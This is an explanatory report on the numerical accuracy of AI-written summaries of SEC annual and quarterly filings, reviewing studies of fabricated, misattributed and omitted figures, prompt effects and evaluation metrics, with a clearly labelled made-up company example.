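# How accurately AI summaries of long financial filings report the numbers

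## What a filing contains and what counts as a numerical error

Investors and analysts use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to condense a company's annual report into a few paragraphs. Much of the report's value lies in its figures, which show what the company sold, earned, spent and owes, and how those amounts have changed. Numerical faithfulness is the degree to which the figures in a summary match the source in value, unit, period and meaning. The source is the report, or whatever part of it the model receives.

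### The filings

Most US public companies must file a Form 10-K every year with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of the US securities markets, and a shorter Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year. According to *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, the SEC's guide for investors, the chief executive and the chief financial officer certify each filing's accuracy, and an independent accountant audits the financial statements in the 10-K. The SEC prescribes the topics and its staff review filings, but the company writes them and the SEC does not vouch for them. The law forbids companies to make materially false statements or to leave out material information if the omission would make the rest misleading, so a filing can break the rules even if every number in it is right. A summary can also mislead through either a false statement or an omission.

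The SEC's proposed rule, *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let companies file a half-yearly Form 10-S instead of quarterly 10-Qs. It was still a proposal in late November 2026, when a group of Wharton professors argued in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) that it overstates the benefits of the change and understates the harms.

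Managers explain the company's results and finances in Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), which is Item 7 of the 10-K and also appears in the 10-Q. Its objective, according to the SEC disclosure rules quoted in Deloitte's *Management’s Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations (MD&A)*, is to provide "material information relevant to an assessment" of the company's condition and results. Under the staff guidance in the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), managers should give the causes of dollar and percentage changes as well as the changes themselves. For example, if sales fell because volume dropped by 20% while prices rose by 10%, they should also explain why volume and prices moved. So a typical figure in an MD&A comes with a comparison and a reason, and a summary has to keep all three together.

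In a 10-Q, managers must discuss material changes between the year to date and the same period of the previous year, according to the rule text in the Federal Register's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021). They must also compare the latest quarter with either the same quarter a year earlier or the quarter just before it. A third-quarter report can therefore contain four different revenue figures (three months and nine months, this year and last), each correct only for its own period.

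Filings give numbers in prose, tables and footnotes. In prose, the same sentence usually explains what a number means. A table cell holds little more than digits. The row label gives the item, the column header gives the period, and a note such as "in thousands", often some distance away, gives the scale. The prose on the same page may be in millions. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a test of AI systems on long financial documents, found that headers, captions, footnotes and page context often determine what a number means, and that a system could retrieve the right table and then read the wrong row. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, examined 1,000 10-Ks whose MD&As averaged about 17,600 words and 488 numbers, and more than half of those numbers appeared only in tables.

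### How a model writes a summary

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. It takes the user's request and the filing as one long sequence and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats the process until the summary is complete. The model generates a figure such as "$412.7 million" the same way it generates words, usually as several tokens, each a probable continuation of the text before it.

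The most probable continuation is usually the right number, because the filing is part of the model's input and models are good at reproducing their input. But no step finds the cell in the table and compares it with what the model has just written. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists this piece-by-piece generation as one of the causes of hallucination, which is plausible output that is false or has no basis. Telling the model to verify its figures makes it generate more text by the same process, which may help but does not add a lookup. A developer can add a program that does the arithmetic or searches the filing for each number, and the assurance then comes from that program.

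Every model also has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and software must cut or divide any longer document. To fit each MD&A into GPT-3.5, one of the 2023 models they tested, Cao and colleagues had to remove an average of 12,656 words, which left fewer than 5,000. The model could only guess at any figure that appeared solely in the removed text. Newer models accept far more text, but a product may still give them only selected parts of a filing.

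It matters, too, whether the model copies a sentence or rephrases it. Cao and colleagues measured this by dropping common words such as "of" and "the" and looking for runs of consecutive words that a summary sentence shares with a sentence in the report:

similarity = (1/|S|) × Σ (|m| + 0.1|m|²)

Here |S| is the number of words left in the summary sentence and |m| is the length of each shared run. The squared term raises the score for long unbroken runs. One summary sentence gave a company's accumulated deficit at March 31, 2020 as $112.3 million. The seven words and numbers left in that sentence matched the report in a single run, so it scored 1 + 0.7 = 1.7. Cao and colleagues treated any sentence that scored above 0.8 as copied.

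A model that rephrases a sentence from a filing has to match the figure to its item, period and unit again, and it can get any of these wrong. Copying the sentence keeps the figure with the words that explain it, but some sentences are unclear out of context. One that opens with "The increase was primarily due to" makes sense only after the sentence before it. If a figure appears only in a table, the model has no sentence to copy and must write one from the labels and the unit note.

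### The errors, with a made-up example

The following extract is made up, and so is the company, Harrow Tools.

> Net sales grew in 2025 because of higher volumes. We paid dividends of $6.2 million and bought back shares for $18.5 million.

| (in thousands) | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $412,680 | $375,160 |
| Gross profit | 148,560 | 138,810 |
| Net income (1) | 21,340 | 30,970 |

> (1) After an impairment charge of $14,200 in 2025.

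An impairment charge is a write-down of an asset that has lost value. Because the unit note applies to the footnote as well, the charge is $14.2 million. Here are six sentences that a model might write about the extract:

| Summary sentence | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales were $412.7 million in 2025. | Correct rounding | 412,680 thousand is 412.68 million |
| Net sales grew by 10.0%. | Correct calculation | (412,680 − 375,160) ÷ 375,160 = 10.0% |
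| Net sales were $412.7 billion in 2025. | Altered figure | The scale is thousands, not millions |
| The company paid dividends of $18.5 million. | Context mismatch | $18.5 million went on share buybacks |
| Management expects net sales of $450 million in 2026. | Invented figure | The source has no forecast |
| Net sales grew by 10.0% to $412.7 million, and gross profit rose to $148.6 million. | Dropped figure | Net income fell, and neither the fall nor the impairment appears |

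A figure in a summary is grounded if the source supports it, either directly or through a correct calculation, as in the first two sentences in the table. An altered figure comes from the source but has the wrong value, unit, period or meaning in the summary. A context mismatch is an altered figure that has the right value but is attached to the wrong item, period or statement. An invented figure is neither in the source nor correctly calculated from it. A dropped figure is one that matters in the source but is missing from the summary.

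A program that only searched the extract for each number would flag two correct sentences, because "412.7" and "10.0" do not appear there, and would pass the false dividend, because "18.5" does. Cao and colleagues found that numbers with no match in the report often came from rounding or simple arithmetic, and that a number with a match could still be wrong, so they checked a sample by hand.

Cossio distinguishes faithfulness, which is adherence to the input, from factuality, which is correctness about the world. If a model adds Harrow's actual share price from its training data, the figure is true but counts as invented because the filing does not contain it. A summary that repeats a company's own misprint is faithful. This is the right standard for someone who wants to know what the filing contains, but it means a faithful summary is no more accurate than its source.

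Researchers classify these errors differently, which makes their counts hard to compare. Cao and colleagues used four types: fabricated numbers, rounding errors, arithmetic errors and context mismatches. One summary in their sample gave a company $600 million in unsecured term loans where the report listed loans of $300 million and $250 million. They called this an arithmetic error, but under the definitions above it is an invented figure, because $600 million is neither in the report nor a correct sum. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of models on SEC filings, has separate labels for wrong periods, wrong units and scales, faulty calculation, and errors of precision such as confusing percentages with basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). For example, Harrow's gross profit fell from 37.0% of net sales to 36.0%, or by 100 basis points, so a summary that said "gross margin fell by 1%" would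 have the correct difference but the wrong unit.

Definitions of a numerical error also vary in strictness. Cao and colleagues give an example of context mismatch in which a summary stated that marketplace subscriptions represented 89% of a company's 2018 revenue. The report gave 89% for both 2018 and 2017. The summary sentence is incomplete but does not seem false, and a more lenient checker would have accepted it.

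Two error rates are common in this field, and they can differ widely for the same set of summaries. The error rate per number is the share of stated figures that are wrong. The error rate per summary is the share of summaries with at least one wrong figure. Suppose 100 summaries state ten figures each and 50 of the 1,000 figures are wrong, a rate of 5% per number. If the errors fall in 50 different summaries, the rate per summary is 50%. If they all fall in five summaries, making every figure in them wrong, the rate per summary is 5%. If each figure has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the expected rate per summary is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The rate per summary matters more to a reader who relies on one summary at a time.

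Neither rate counts dropped figures. A summary with no numbers in it has no wrong ones, and scores perfectly on both.

### When a missing figure counts as dropped

A checker can identify a wrong value by comparing it with the filing. A missing value is harder to judge, because every summary must leave out most of the figures in its source. Counting an omission as an error requires a standard for which figures are important enough to keep. Cossio counts the omission of "crucial details" as a possible form of hallucination, but a checker must still decide which details are crucial.

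One standard is a reference text, an existing piece of writing that covers what a good summary should cover. *Long Text and Multi-Table Summarization* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) used the text that managers write in the MD&A about results of operations and liquidity (the company's ability to raise and generate cash) as the target summaries. The model received the rest of the 10-K, including its tables, as input. This approach provided 21,125 annual reports with reference texts already written by people who know the business. But those people also have an interest in how the business looks, and they may pass over a figure that an outsider wants. Cao and colleagues used no reference text, arguing that a long document can have many good summaries. They described how models used numbers instead of scoring what the models left out.

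Another standard is an expert's list of the facts that a summary must contain. A grader counts how many appear. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, uses a similar method, in which a model judge (a language model that grades another's output) receives the source, a list of key facts from it, and the summary. But the judge looks for unsupported claims, and none of its ten error categories covers a missing fact. The closest, "omission of qualifiers", concerns lost hedges. A summary could therefore leave out half of the list and still be judged free of errors. Lists also depend on who writes them, since a lender and a shareholder look for different things in the same filing.

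The remaining standard is the effect on a decision, by which an omitted figure matters if its absence changes what the reader does. US securities law uses a similar idea. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, Atkins cites that case when he complains that current rules elicit a mass of immaterial information along with the material. If he is right, a summary helps its reader by leaving out the immaterial figures. The decision standard comes closest to what investors care about, but it is awkward to apply because it requires a particular reader with a specific choice to make. It also misses any omission that happens to leave that choice unchanged.

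These standards can give different results for the same sentence. The last example in the table omits Harrow's $18.5 million of share buybacks and its $14.2 million impairment charge. If the reference text is the managers' two sentences of prose, only the buybacks count as a dropped figure, because the impairment isn't mentioned there. An analyst's list would very probably include the impairment, which helps explain why net income fell by 31% while sales rose. Under the decision standard, whether the omissions count as errors depends on whether the reader would still have bought the shares after seeing the missing figures.

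## Direct checks of AI summaries of annual reports

The most direct way to test a model on this task is to have it summarize many annual reports and compare the summaries with the reports. Cao and colleagues did this with 1,000 10-Ks. They used a program to trace the numbers in every summary, and the lead author then checked a small sample by hand. They chose their models in July 2023, before even Claude 3 came out in March 2024, so none of their error rates applies to a product on sale today. But the study appears not to have been repeated on newer models, and the most common mistake they found keeps appearing in later tests.

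### Five models from 2023

Cao and colleagues drew the 10-Ks at random from EDGAR, the SEC's online archive of filings. They extracted the MD&A from each and asked for a summary, without saying who would read it or what it should contain. The models were Claude 2.0 and 2.1 from Anthropic, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, and Command from Cohere, all with large context windows for the time. Some MD&As were still too long to fit. GPT-4 missed an average of 143 words, Claude 2.0 436 and Cohere's model 7,690, while GPT-3.5 missed most of the text.

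Two of the five models could not do the task. GPT-3.5 wrote 831 of its 1,000 summaries without a single number, even though the text left after the cuts held 146 numbers on average. It produced about 120 words of generic description instead. Cohere's model answered 46.7% of the requests with an apology that it could not identify the relevant information. Its completed summaries averaged 6.9 numbers, but about 35% of those numbers matched nothing in the MD&A, and the hand check did not cover them. The rest of the study deals with the two Claude models and GPT-4.

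### Which numbers reached the summaries

A search pattern picked out the numbers in each MD&A and each summary, skipping dates and names such as "COVID-19". The program then sorted the numbers in a summary by where the same value appeared in the MD&A. These are the averages per document:

| Where the number appears in the MD&A | MD&A | Claude 2.1 summary | GPT-4 summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 137.8 | 4.7 | 3.3 |
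| Tables only | 302.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Text and tables | 47.2 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Neither | – | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| All | 488.0 | 11.6 | 5.8 |

Claude 2.1 included one number for every 42 in the MD&A, and GPT-4 included one for every 84. Claude 2.1 also wrote less, about 230 words compared with about 422 for GPT-4. Numbers made up 5.0% of Claude 2.1's word count and 1.4% of GPT-4's, compared with 2.8% in the MD&A itself.

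In one example of dilution, GPT-4 wrote that net income and net sales had increased between 2017 and 2018, while gross profit had fallen as a percentage of sales. In the MD&A, net income rose from $57.8 million to $80.9 million, sales rose by $215.7 million, or 15.4%, and gross margin fell by 150 basis points to 28.3%. The summary gave the direction of each change correctly but left out every figure. A check for wrong numbers would find no errors, but an investor would have to go back to the filing to judge how good the year was.

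About 62% of the numbers in an average MD&A appeared only in tables, but such numbers made up 8% of those in Claude 2.1's summaries and 5% of those in GPT-4's. A number that appeared in both text and tables had roughly a 6.6% chance of appearing in a Claude 2.1 summary, compared with 3.4% for a number found only in the text and 0.3% for one found only in a table.

Cao and colleagues treat the low share as a weakness, especially in GPT-4, but part of it may reflect sensible selection. Managers write about the figures they consider important, so they have already singled out the numbers that appear in both the text and the tables. Tables also hold dozens of subtotals that no summary needs. Claude 2, at least, could use tables. In one summary it combined table rows to state that a company had drawn $72.6 million on its credit facility and had $104.7 million left.

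The counting method also understates how much the summaries drew on tables, because it counts any rounded table figure as "neither". But even if every unmatched number came from a table, table-only figures would make up only 32% of the numbers in Claude 2.1's summaries and 13% of those in GPT-4's, well below their 62% share of the source. The models therefore did favor numbers from the prose, though it is unclear how much harm this did. Assessing the harm would require judging which of the 488 numbers mattered, which was not part of the study.

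### Why the beginning of the report dominates

Cao and colleagues also checked which part of the MD&A the summaries drew on. They used the similarity score from the previous section to find summary sentences that closely copied a sentence in the MD&A, then noted how far into the document the original appeared. Most of the originals came from the beginning. For GPT-4, more than 60% came from the first fifth of the MD&A and less than 10% from the middle.

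That could be a fault or sensible, since an MD&A usually opens with an overview, which a person in a hurry would read too. To find out which, the researchers randomly shuffled the paragraphs of each MD&A, treating each table as one paragraph, and asked for new summaries. A model that selects important content will still quote the overview after it has moved, while a model that favors whatever comes first will quote the paragraphs that the shuffle put at the start.

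Claude quoted evenly from throughout the shuffled text. When the researchers traced those sentences back to their original positions, most again came from the beginning, which means Claude had found the important passages wherever they were. GPT-4 still quoted from the top, although the top was now a random selection. Cost limited the GPT-4 test to 100 reports.

The test can only trace sentences that a model copied. Near-copies of a single sentence made up 42% of Claude 2.1's summary sentences and 32% of GPT-4's. Including sentences that merged two originals raises the shares to 56% and 41% and gives similar results, but the test did not trace the rest. It also tracked whole sentences rather than the figures in them. Still, companies often discuss debt and cash in the later parts of an MD&A, so a model with GPT-4's tendency could omit an upcoming repayment simply because of where it appears.

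Newer models may no longer have this position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is pronounced in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable values that make up a model) and nearly absent in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. The finding is encouraging, but it concerns how well models answer, which is a different task from choosing what to put in a summary. There appears to be no published attempt to run the shuffle test on filings with a reasoning model, though it would now cost little.

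### The hand check

A program can find a summary's number in the report, but it cannot tell whether the summary uses that number correctly. Cao and colleagues first tried to have GPT-4 do this check, but it could not do so accurately. The lead author instead read the summaries that Claude 2.0, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 each wrote of 20 randomly chosen reports, 60 summaries in all. For each number, the lead author first pulled up every sentence in the report with the same value in any format, such as "1,000,000" and "1M". The number counted as correct if one of those sentences fit the way the summary used it. Otherwise, the lead author searched the whole report and either recorded a source or chose an error type and wrote down the reason.

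The published results are percentages, but the counts can be inferred from them. Claude 2.0's error rates in the four categories were 0.81%, 1.21%, 0.40% and 2.43%, which match 2, 3, 1 and 6 errors out of 247 figures. A total of 247 is about 12 figures per summary, close to Claude 2.0's average of 11 over all 1,000 reports. The same method gives totals of 252 figures for Claude 2.1 and 122 for GPT-4.

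| | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated numbers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Arithmetic errors | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rounding errors | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Context mismatches | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors without a category | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All errors | 16 | 10 | 7 |
| Figures checked | 247 | 252 | 122 |
| Published error rate per number | 6.48% | 3.97% | 5.74% |
| 95% confidence interval | 4.0–10.3% | 2.2–7.1% | 2.8–11.4% |

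The row of errors without a category accounts for a gap between the published category figures and the published totals. Claude 2.0's four categories sum to 4.85%, but its total is 6.48%, a difference of four errors. GPT-4's sum to 4.92%, but its total is 5.74%, a difference of one error. Either the annotator found errors that fit none of the four categories, or the paper contains a mistake. The discrepancy makes little difference, since the lower totals also lie well inside the confidence intervals.

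Those intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, show the range of true error rates compatible with a sample of this size. They are wide and overlap too much to rank the models. Claude 2.1 has the lowest error rate, but chance could easily explain its lead over Claude 2.0. The paper's headline finding that models get about 5% of figures wrong is a fair description of all three together (33 errors in 621 figures), but the data support little more than that.

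Half of the 28 classified errors were context mismatches. Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary that presents $75 million in profit as debt. Another six were rounding errors. In their example, a summary reported a $144 million impairment of intangible assets, which did not match the table's figure for that item. Four were arithmetic errors, including the $600 million of term loans that should have been $550 million.

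Only four of the 621 figures were fabricated, but one of these cases involved a key figure, net income. The summary stated that it was $39 million in 2018, compared to $33 million in 2017, and the annotator could find no source for this in the annual report. We also count arithmetic errors as invented figures, which brings the number of invented figures to eight and leaves 20 altered ones.

GPT-4 fabricated none of its 122 figures and made no arithmetic errors. Cao and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to copy. That explanation has some support, since only 8% of GPT-4's numbers had no match in the MD&A, against 24% for Claude 2.1, so it rounded and calculated less. But Claude fabricated only about 0.8% of its figures, and at that rate a sample of 122 would contain no fabricated numbers more than a third of the time, so GPT-4's result is weak evidence that it was less likely to fabricate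 numbers.

A single annotator did all the annotation, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed. This matters most for context mismatches. For example, many careful readers would accept the summary described in the previous section that gave marketplace subscriptions as 89% of revenue. If a second reader accepted half of the mismatches, Claude 2.1's rate would drop from 4.0% to 3.2% and GPT-4's from 5.7% to 4.1%.

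A more serious problem for an investor is that every error counts the same. The fabricated net income and the 89% each count as one error, though the first could change a reader's view of the company and the second almost certainly would not. The reports are also old. The dated examples in the paper run from 2015 to 2020, so some of these filings may have been in the models' training data, an advantage the models would not have with a new report.

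### From errors per number to errors per summary

With *n* figures in a summary and an independent chance *p* of error in each, the expected error rate per summary is, as before,

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the hand-checked sample, summaries contained an average of 12.35 figures for Claude 2.0, 12.6 for Claude 2.1 and 6.1 for GPT-4. At the published error rates, about 56% of Claude 2.0's summaries would contain at least one error (plausible range 40–74%), compared with 40% for Claude 2.1 (24–61%) and 30% for GPT-4 (16–52%). The ranges reflect the uncertainty in the published rates.

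These estimates assume that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. A model that misreads the unit note above a table will get every figure from that table wrong, and some reports are harder than others. When errors cluster, fewer summaries contain one, so the true shares were probably lower than these estimates. The paper does not report how the errors were distributed across summaries. Claude 2.0 made 16 errors in 20 summaries, so at most 80% of its summaries contained an error. The corresponding limits are 50% for Claude 2.1 and 35% for GPT-4.

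GPT-4 produced the fewest summaries with a mistake, even though its error rate per number was higher than Claude 2.1's, because it stated half as many figures. A reader who chose a model on this measure would therefore get one that reports fewer figures.

### Asking for more numbers

Cao and colleagues tried to get more figures out of GPT-4 by changing the prompt. The simple prompt only asked for a summary. A second asked for "specific numeric values and key statistics", a third asked for the numbers in the tables, and a fourth made both requests. The results per summary were:

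| Prompt | Text only | Tables only | Text and tables | Neither | All numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| Numbers | 8.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 14.3 |
| Tables | 5.9 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Numbers and tables | 10.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 18.9 |

The plain request for numbers more than doubled the count, and the combined request more than tripled it, with hardly any change in length. So GPT-4 had been able to report these figures all along. The request for table numbers also produced more numbers, but oddly, almost all of the extra ones came from the text rather than the tables.

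The percentages behind the table fit whole counts of 143, 94 and 189 numbers, which suggests that each new prompt ran on only ten reports, compared with 1,000 for the simple prompt. If so, the table prompt's 0.2 represents just two numbers, too few to conclude that asking for table figures backfired.

Cao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4, even with better prompts, used fewer table numbers than Claude 2 did with the simple prompt. This is true of the share of summary numbers that came from tables, which was 6.9% for GPT-4 and 8.4% for Claude 2.1. But GPT-4 with the combined prompt used slightly more table numbers per summary, 1.3 against 1.0. A reader looking for a particular figure from a table needs the summary to include it, whatever share of the other numbers came from the text.

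More figures also mean more chances to be wrong. If GPT-4's error rate stayed at 5.74% per number, increasing the figures per summary from 6.1 to 18.9 would raise the share of summaries with an error from about 30% to about 67%, again assuming errors are independent. It is unknown whether the rate did stay the same. Numbers with no match in the MD&A rose from 0.5 to 3.2 per summary. Many of these may be correct roundings and differences, but any invented figures would also be among them.

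The fifth prompt, aimed directly at accuracy, had the model work step by step, reading the whole MD&A, picking out the key topics, and attending to the tables before writing. Every number had to come from the report or a verified calculation, be rounded correctly, and have clear context. Summaries from this prompt had about 11 numbers each, roughly double the count from the simple prompt. In a check of ten summaries, GPT-4 made fewer errors with this prompt, but Claude 2.1 did not. Ten GPT-4 summaries would contain about 113 numbers, with six or seven errors expected at the earlier rate, so a drop of a few could easily be luck. The prompt's instructions were sensible, but the evidence that it doubled the count of numbers is stronger than the evidence that it improved accuracy.

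### What exists for newer models

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have counted the figures in annual-report summaries by a 2025 or 2026 model, or checked them by hand to get an error rate per number. There also seems to be no newer comparison of how many figures summaries include or get wrong under different prompts. The closest, *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), instead measured how often summaries changed investment decisions. Asking for context lowered that rate from 31.5% to 21.2% for summaries of 10-Q MD&As.

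In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two professionals with experience in financial reporting judged newer summaries, 20 by GPT-4o and 20 by a model running locally, alongside summaries that people had written for actual use. They liked the language but noticed that GPT-4o sometimes left out key drivers of a result or mixed gains and losses in a confusing way. One of them also reported changes that the summary assigned to the wrong region. These errors amount to dropped figures and context mismatches, but the reviewers rated whole summaries, so the study doesn't give an error rate per number.

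*SAHM* (2026), a set of tests in Arabic finance, includes a task in which GPT-5 had to summarize financial reports by selecting sentences from them. In 42.5% of its errors, GPT-5 chose background sentences over key financial figures. In another 16.3%, it copied the entire report instead of cutting it to 30–40% of its length, and in 11.3% it included content from unrelated reports. Because these percentages are shares of the errors, they do not show how often GPT-5 failed. They suggest that a much stronger model than GPT-4 could still leave out key figures, even when it only had to copy sentences.

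*LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original setting, with GPT-5-nano summaries of 10-K text and tables. But its three annotators rated claims to test an automatic score that covers links between figures and explanations, among other things.

Studies of tasks other than summarization have used larger samples. Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes an academic study in which AI extracted numbers from 5,000 annual reports. Its error rate ranged from 9.19% to 18.24% depending on the format of the filing. The rate was lowest with XBRL, a digital format that tags each number with its item, period and unit, which a model has to work out for itself when it reads a plain table.

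In the most useful recent study, *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) put 540 questions about SEC filings to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model searched a fixed collection of 2,163 documents, quoted lines from them, chose formulas for a program to calculate, and wrote a short report. A scoring program then checked whether each number's digits matched the source and, separately, whether the number referred to the right company, item, period, unit and scope.

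Claude got the digits right 99.0% of the time, GPT 98.8% and DeepSeek 95.2%. More often, the models gave the right digits but misstated what they meant. This happened with 6.2% of Claude's scored numbers, 5.3% of GPT's and 14.9% of DeepSeek's, and it accounted for most of each model's failures. For example, GPT-6 Astra reported that the Point72 group, a set of affiliated investment managers, held 256 shares of a company. In the filing, 256 was one member's holding, and the group held 2,854,645 shares.

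This is the same kind of error as the 2023 context mismatch, though Zhu and colleagues define it more broadly to include errors of scale, such as reading dollars as thousands of dollars, and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Many of their questions are deliberate traps about investment managers' holdings and executives' deferred pay, which have little to do with an ordinary summary. On the 120 questions about companies' financial statements, the rate of right numbers with the wrong meaning was only 0.7% for GPT and 1.8% for Claude, but 5.4% for DeepSeek. A hurried analyst might make the mistakes that remained. Claude gave Exxon Mobil's long-term debt due within one year, 4,892, as its total current debt, which was 4,955. DeepSeek presented a Microsoft debt figure from a first-quarter report as the year-end amount.

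Models have very likely improved, but comparing Claude Opus 5.5's 1.8% with Claude 2.1's 4% cannot measure the improvement, because the tasks differed. A model answering a question is told which figure to give, whereas a model writing a summary has to choose the figures and write a sentence about each. Claude and GPT also declined to answer for about 17% of the items in the questions, and the program could not score 37% of the numbers that Claude wrote.

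The scores should be read with some caution. A financial analyst with seven years of experience checked 360 of the scored numbers against the filings and found that the program had accepted some wrong numbers and rejected some right ones. With the analyst's labels, 88.0% of all scored numbers had the right meaning, close to the program's 90.6%. This comparison used a repaired version of the program. An earlier version had passed only 70.8% of Claude's numbers on meaning, and the same answers scored 93.8% after Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 kinds of fault in it.

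## Comparison with the text that managers wrote

Someone checking a summary by hand can find wrong figures, but to find missing ones they need a standard for which figures are important. Liu and colleagues used the managers' text as that standard in FINDSum, a large test for summarization models. Zhou and colleagues later used FINDSum to study summaries that attach the wrong explanation to a correct figure, an error that a search for wrong numbers would miss.

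### The FINDSum dataset

FINDSum contains 21,125 10-Ks from 3,794 companies. Each report appears in two separate tests, one with the managers' text on results of operations (revenue, costs and profit) as the reference summary and one with their text on liquidity. The model receives the rest of the report, which averages about 45,600 words of text plus dozens of tables. Companies repeat much of their wording from year to year, so Liu and colleagues put all of a company's reports in either the training data or the test data.

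| Average per report | Results of operations | Liquidity |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the managers' text | 661 | 1,058 |
| Figures in the managers' text | 24.3 | 32.3 |
| Share of those figures that also appear in the input text | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The last row shows that the input text, without the tables, contains only about a quarter of the managers' figures on results and two-fifths of those on liquidity. In CNN/Daily Mail, a widely used set of news articles, the share is 79%, and the average reference summary has fewer than one figure. The models that Cao and colleagues tested could take most of their figures from the managers' prose, but in FINDSum that prose is the reference summary, so the figures have to come mainly from tables.

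Some numbers in the text that managers wrote are not in the filing's tables. *Neural Abstractive Summarization for Long Text and Multiple Tables* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the total change in a company's operating assets and liabilities, which a model can get only by adding up the components.

The managers' text has drawbacks as a standard for a good summary. It is long, and the average liquidity section has almost three times as many figures as one of Claude 2.1's summaries. Managers may also write to make the company look good. *Grounding Long Financial Text with Semantically-Enriched Tables via Multimodal Learning* (2026) cites earlier research finding that managers often pad the MD&A with positive language when earnings are poor, and that struggling companies often reuse the previous year's text to avoid disclosing specific risks. A model that matched such a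 text perfectly would reproduce the positive slant and leave out the same risks.

### Three scores for numbers

Liu and colleagues score a summary by comparing three sets of numbers: those in the managers' text (S), those in the model's summary (H) and those in the input (D). If M(X, Y) is the count of numbers that appear in both X and Y, the scores are:

number precision = M(H, S) / |H|

number coverage = M(H, S) / M(D, S)

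number selection = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Precision is the share of the summary's numbers that the managers also used. Coverage is the number of matches divided by the number of managers' figures that were available in the input, so a model isn't penalized for leaving out a figure it would have had to calculate. If it does calculate one that matches, the match still counts, so coverage could in principle exceed 100%. Number selection is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so it is low if either is low.

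Suppose the managers of Harrow Tools, the made-up company from the first section, had written this:

> Net sales grew by 10.0% to $412.7 million, and gross profit was $148.6 million. We paid dividends of $6.2 million and bought back shares for $18.5 million.

The text has five figures. Four of them also appear in the rest of the report, and the 10.0% requires a calculation. Now take two summaries:

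> A. Net sales rose to $412.7 million and gross profit to $148.6 million, but net income fell from $31.0 million to $21.3 million after an impairment charge of $14.2 million.

> B. Net sales were $412.7 million and gross profit was $148.6 million. The company paid dividends of $18.5 million and bought back shares for $6.2 million.

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Figures stated | 5 | 4 |
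| Figures that match the managers' text | 2 | 4 |
| Number precision | 2/5 = 40% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Number coverage | 2/4 = 50% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Number selection | 44% | 100% |
| Wrong figures | 0 | 2 |

Summary A is entirely correct and includes the worst news of the year, but three of its figures lower its precision because the managers did not mention them. Summary B swaps the figures for dividends and buybacks, yet its precision is perfect. Precision therefore does not measure how many of a summary's figures are wrong.

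When Zhou and colleagues gave the whole input to GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, its number precision was about 21% on results and 17% on liquidity. Most of the shortfall probably comes from correct figures that the managers did not include in their own text. If the scores measured accuracy, they would mean that the model got around four-fifths of its figures wrong, which no other evidence supports.

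The older models in the original study show the opposite problem, where the score counts a wrong figure as a match. A trucking company's managers wrote that revenue had risen by $17.1 million, or 3.2%, to $545.7 million. A summary from one of the better models gave the rise as $17.1 million, or 17.1%, to the same total. The score compares numbers without their units, so the false 17.1% matches the managers' $17.1 million. The same summary attributed the rise to an increase in fuel surcharges, although the figures it gave show a fall from $107.8 million to $102.5 million.

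Those models had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of managers' texts, from which they could learn what managers usually mention. The best of them scored 27.0% for number selection on liquidity, compared with 25.1% for GPT-5-nano with the whole document. The comparison is rough because the two studies used test sets of different sizes, and the older model's higher score is not a good reason to consider it more reliable.

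The scores work better for comparing versions of one model. When Liu and colleagues added selected table cells to the input of BigBird-PEGASUS, a model built for long documents, its coverage on results rose from 23.8% to 35.8% and its precision from 13.2% to 16.5%. In one example, a drug developer used $85.0 million of cash in its operations. The version without tables gave $64.6 million, while two versions with tables gave $85.0 million and $81.0 million. In a case study in a later paper, Liu and colleagues found that most of the numbers from the version without tables were inaccurate.

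In another approach, one model wrote sentences with blanks for the table figures, and a second model filled the blanks. Models that picked a value from the table filled them better than models that generated one, which sometimes produced inaccurate numbers. But the first step often limited the result. In the case study, the summary named many important items without giving their values because the first model had not left blanks for them.

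### A correct figure with the wrong explanation

A summary can give a correct figure and a true explanation but wrongly connect them. Zhou and colleagues call this quantitative-narrative misalignment. Under the definitions in the first section, it is a context mismatch, which was the most common type of classified error in the hand check by Cao and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues cite that check as their motivation.

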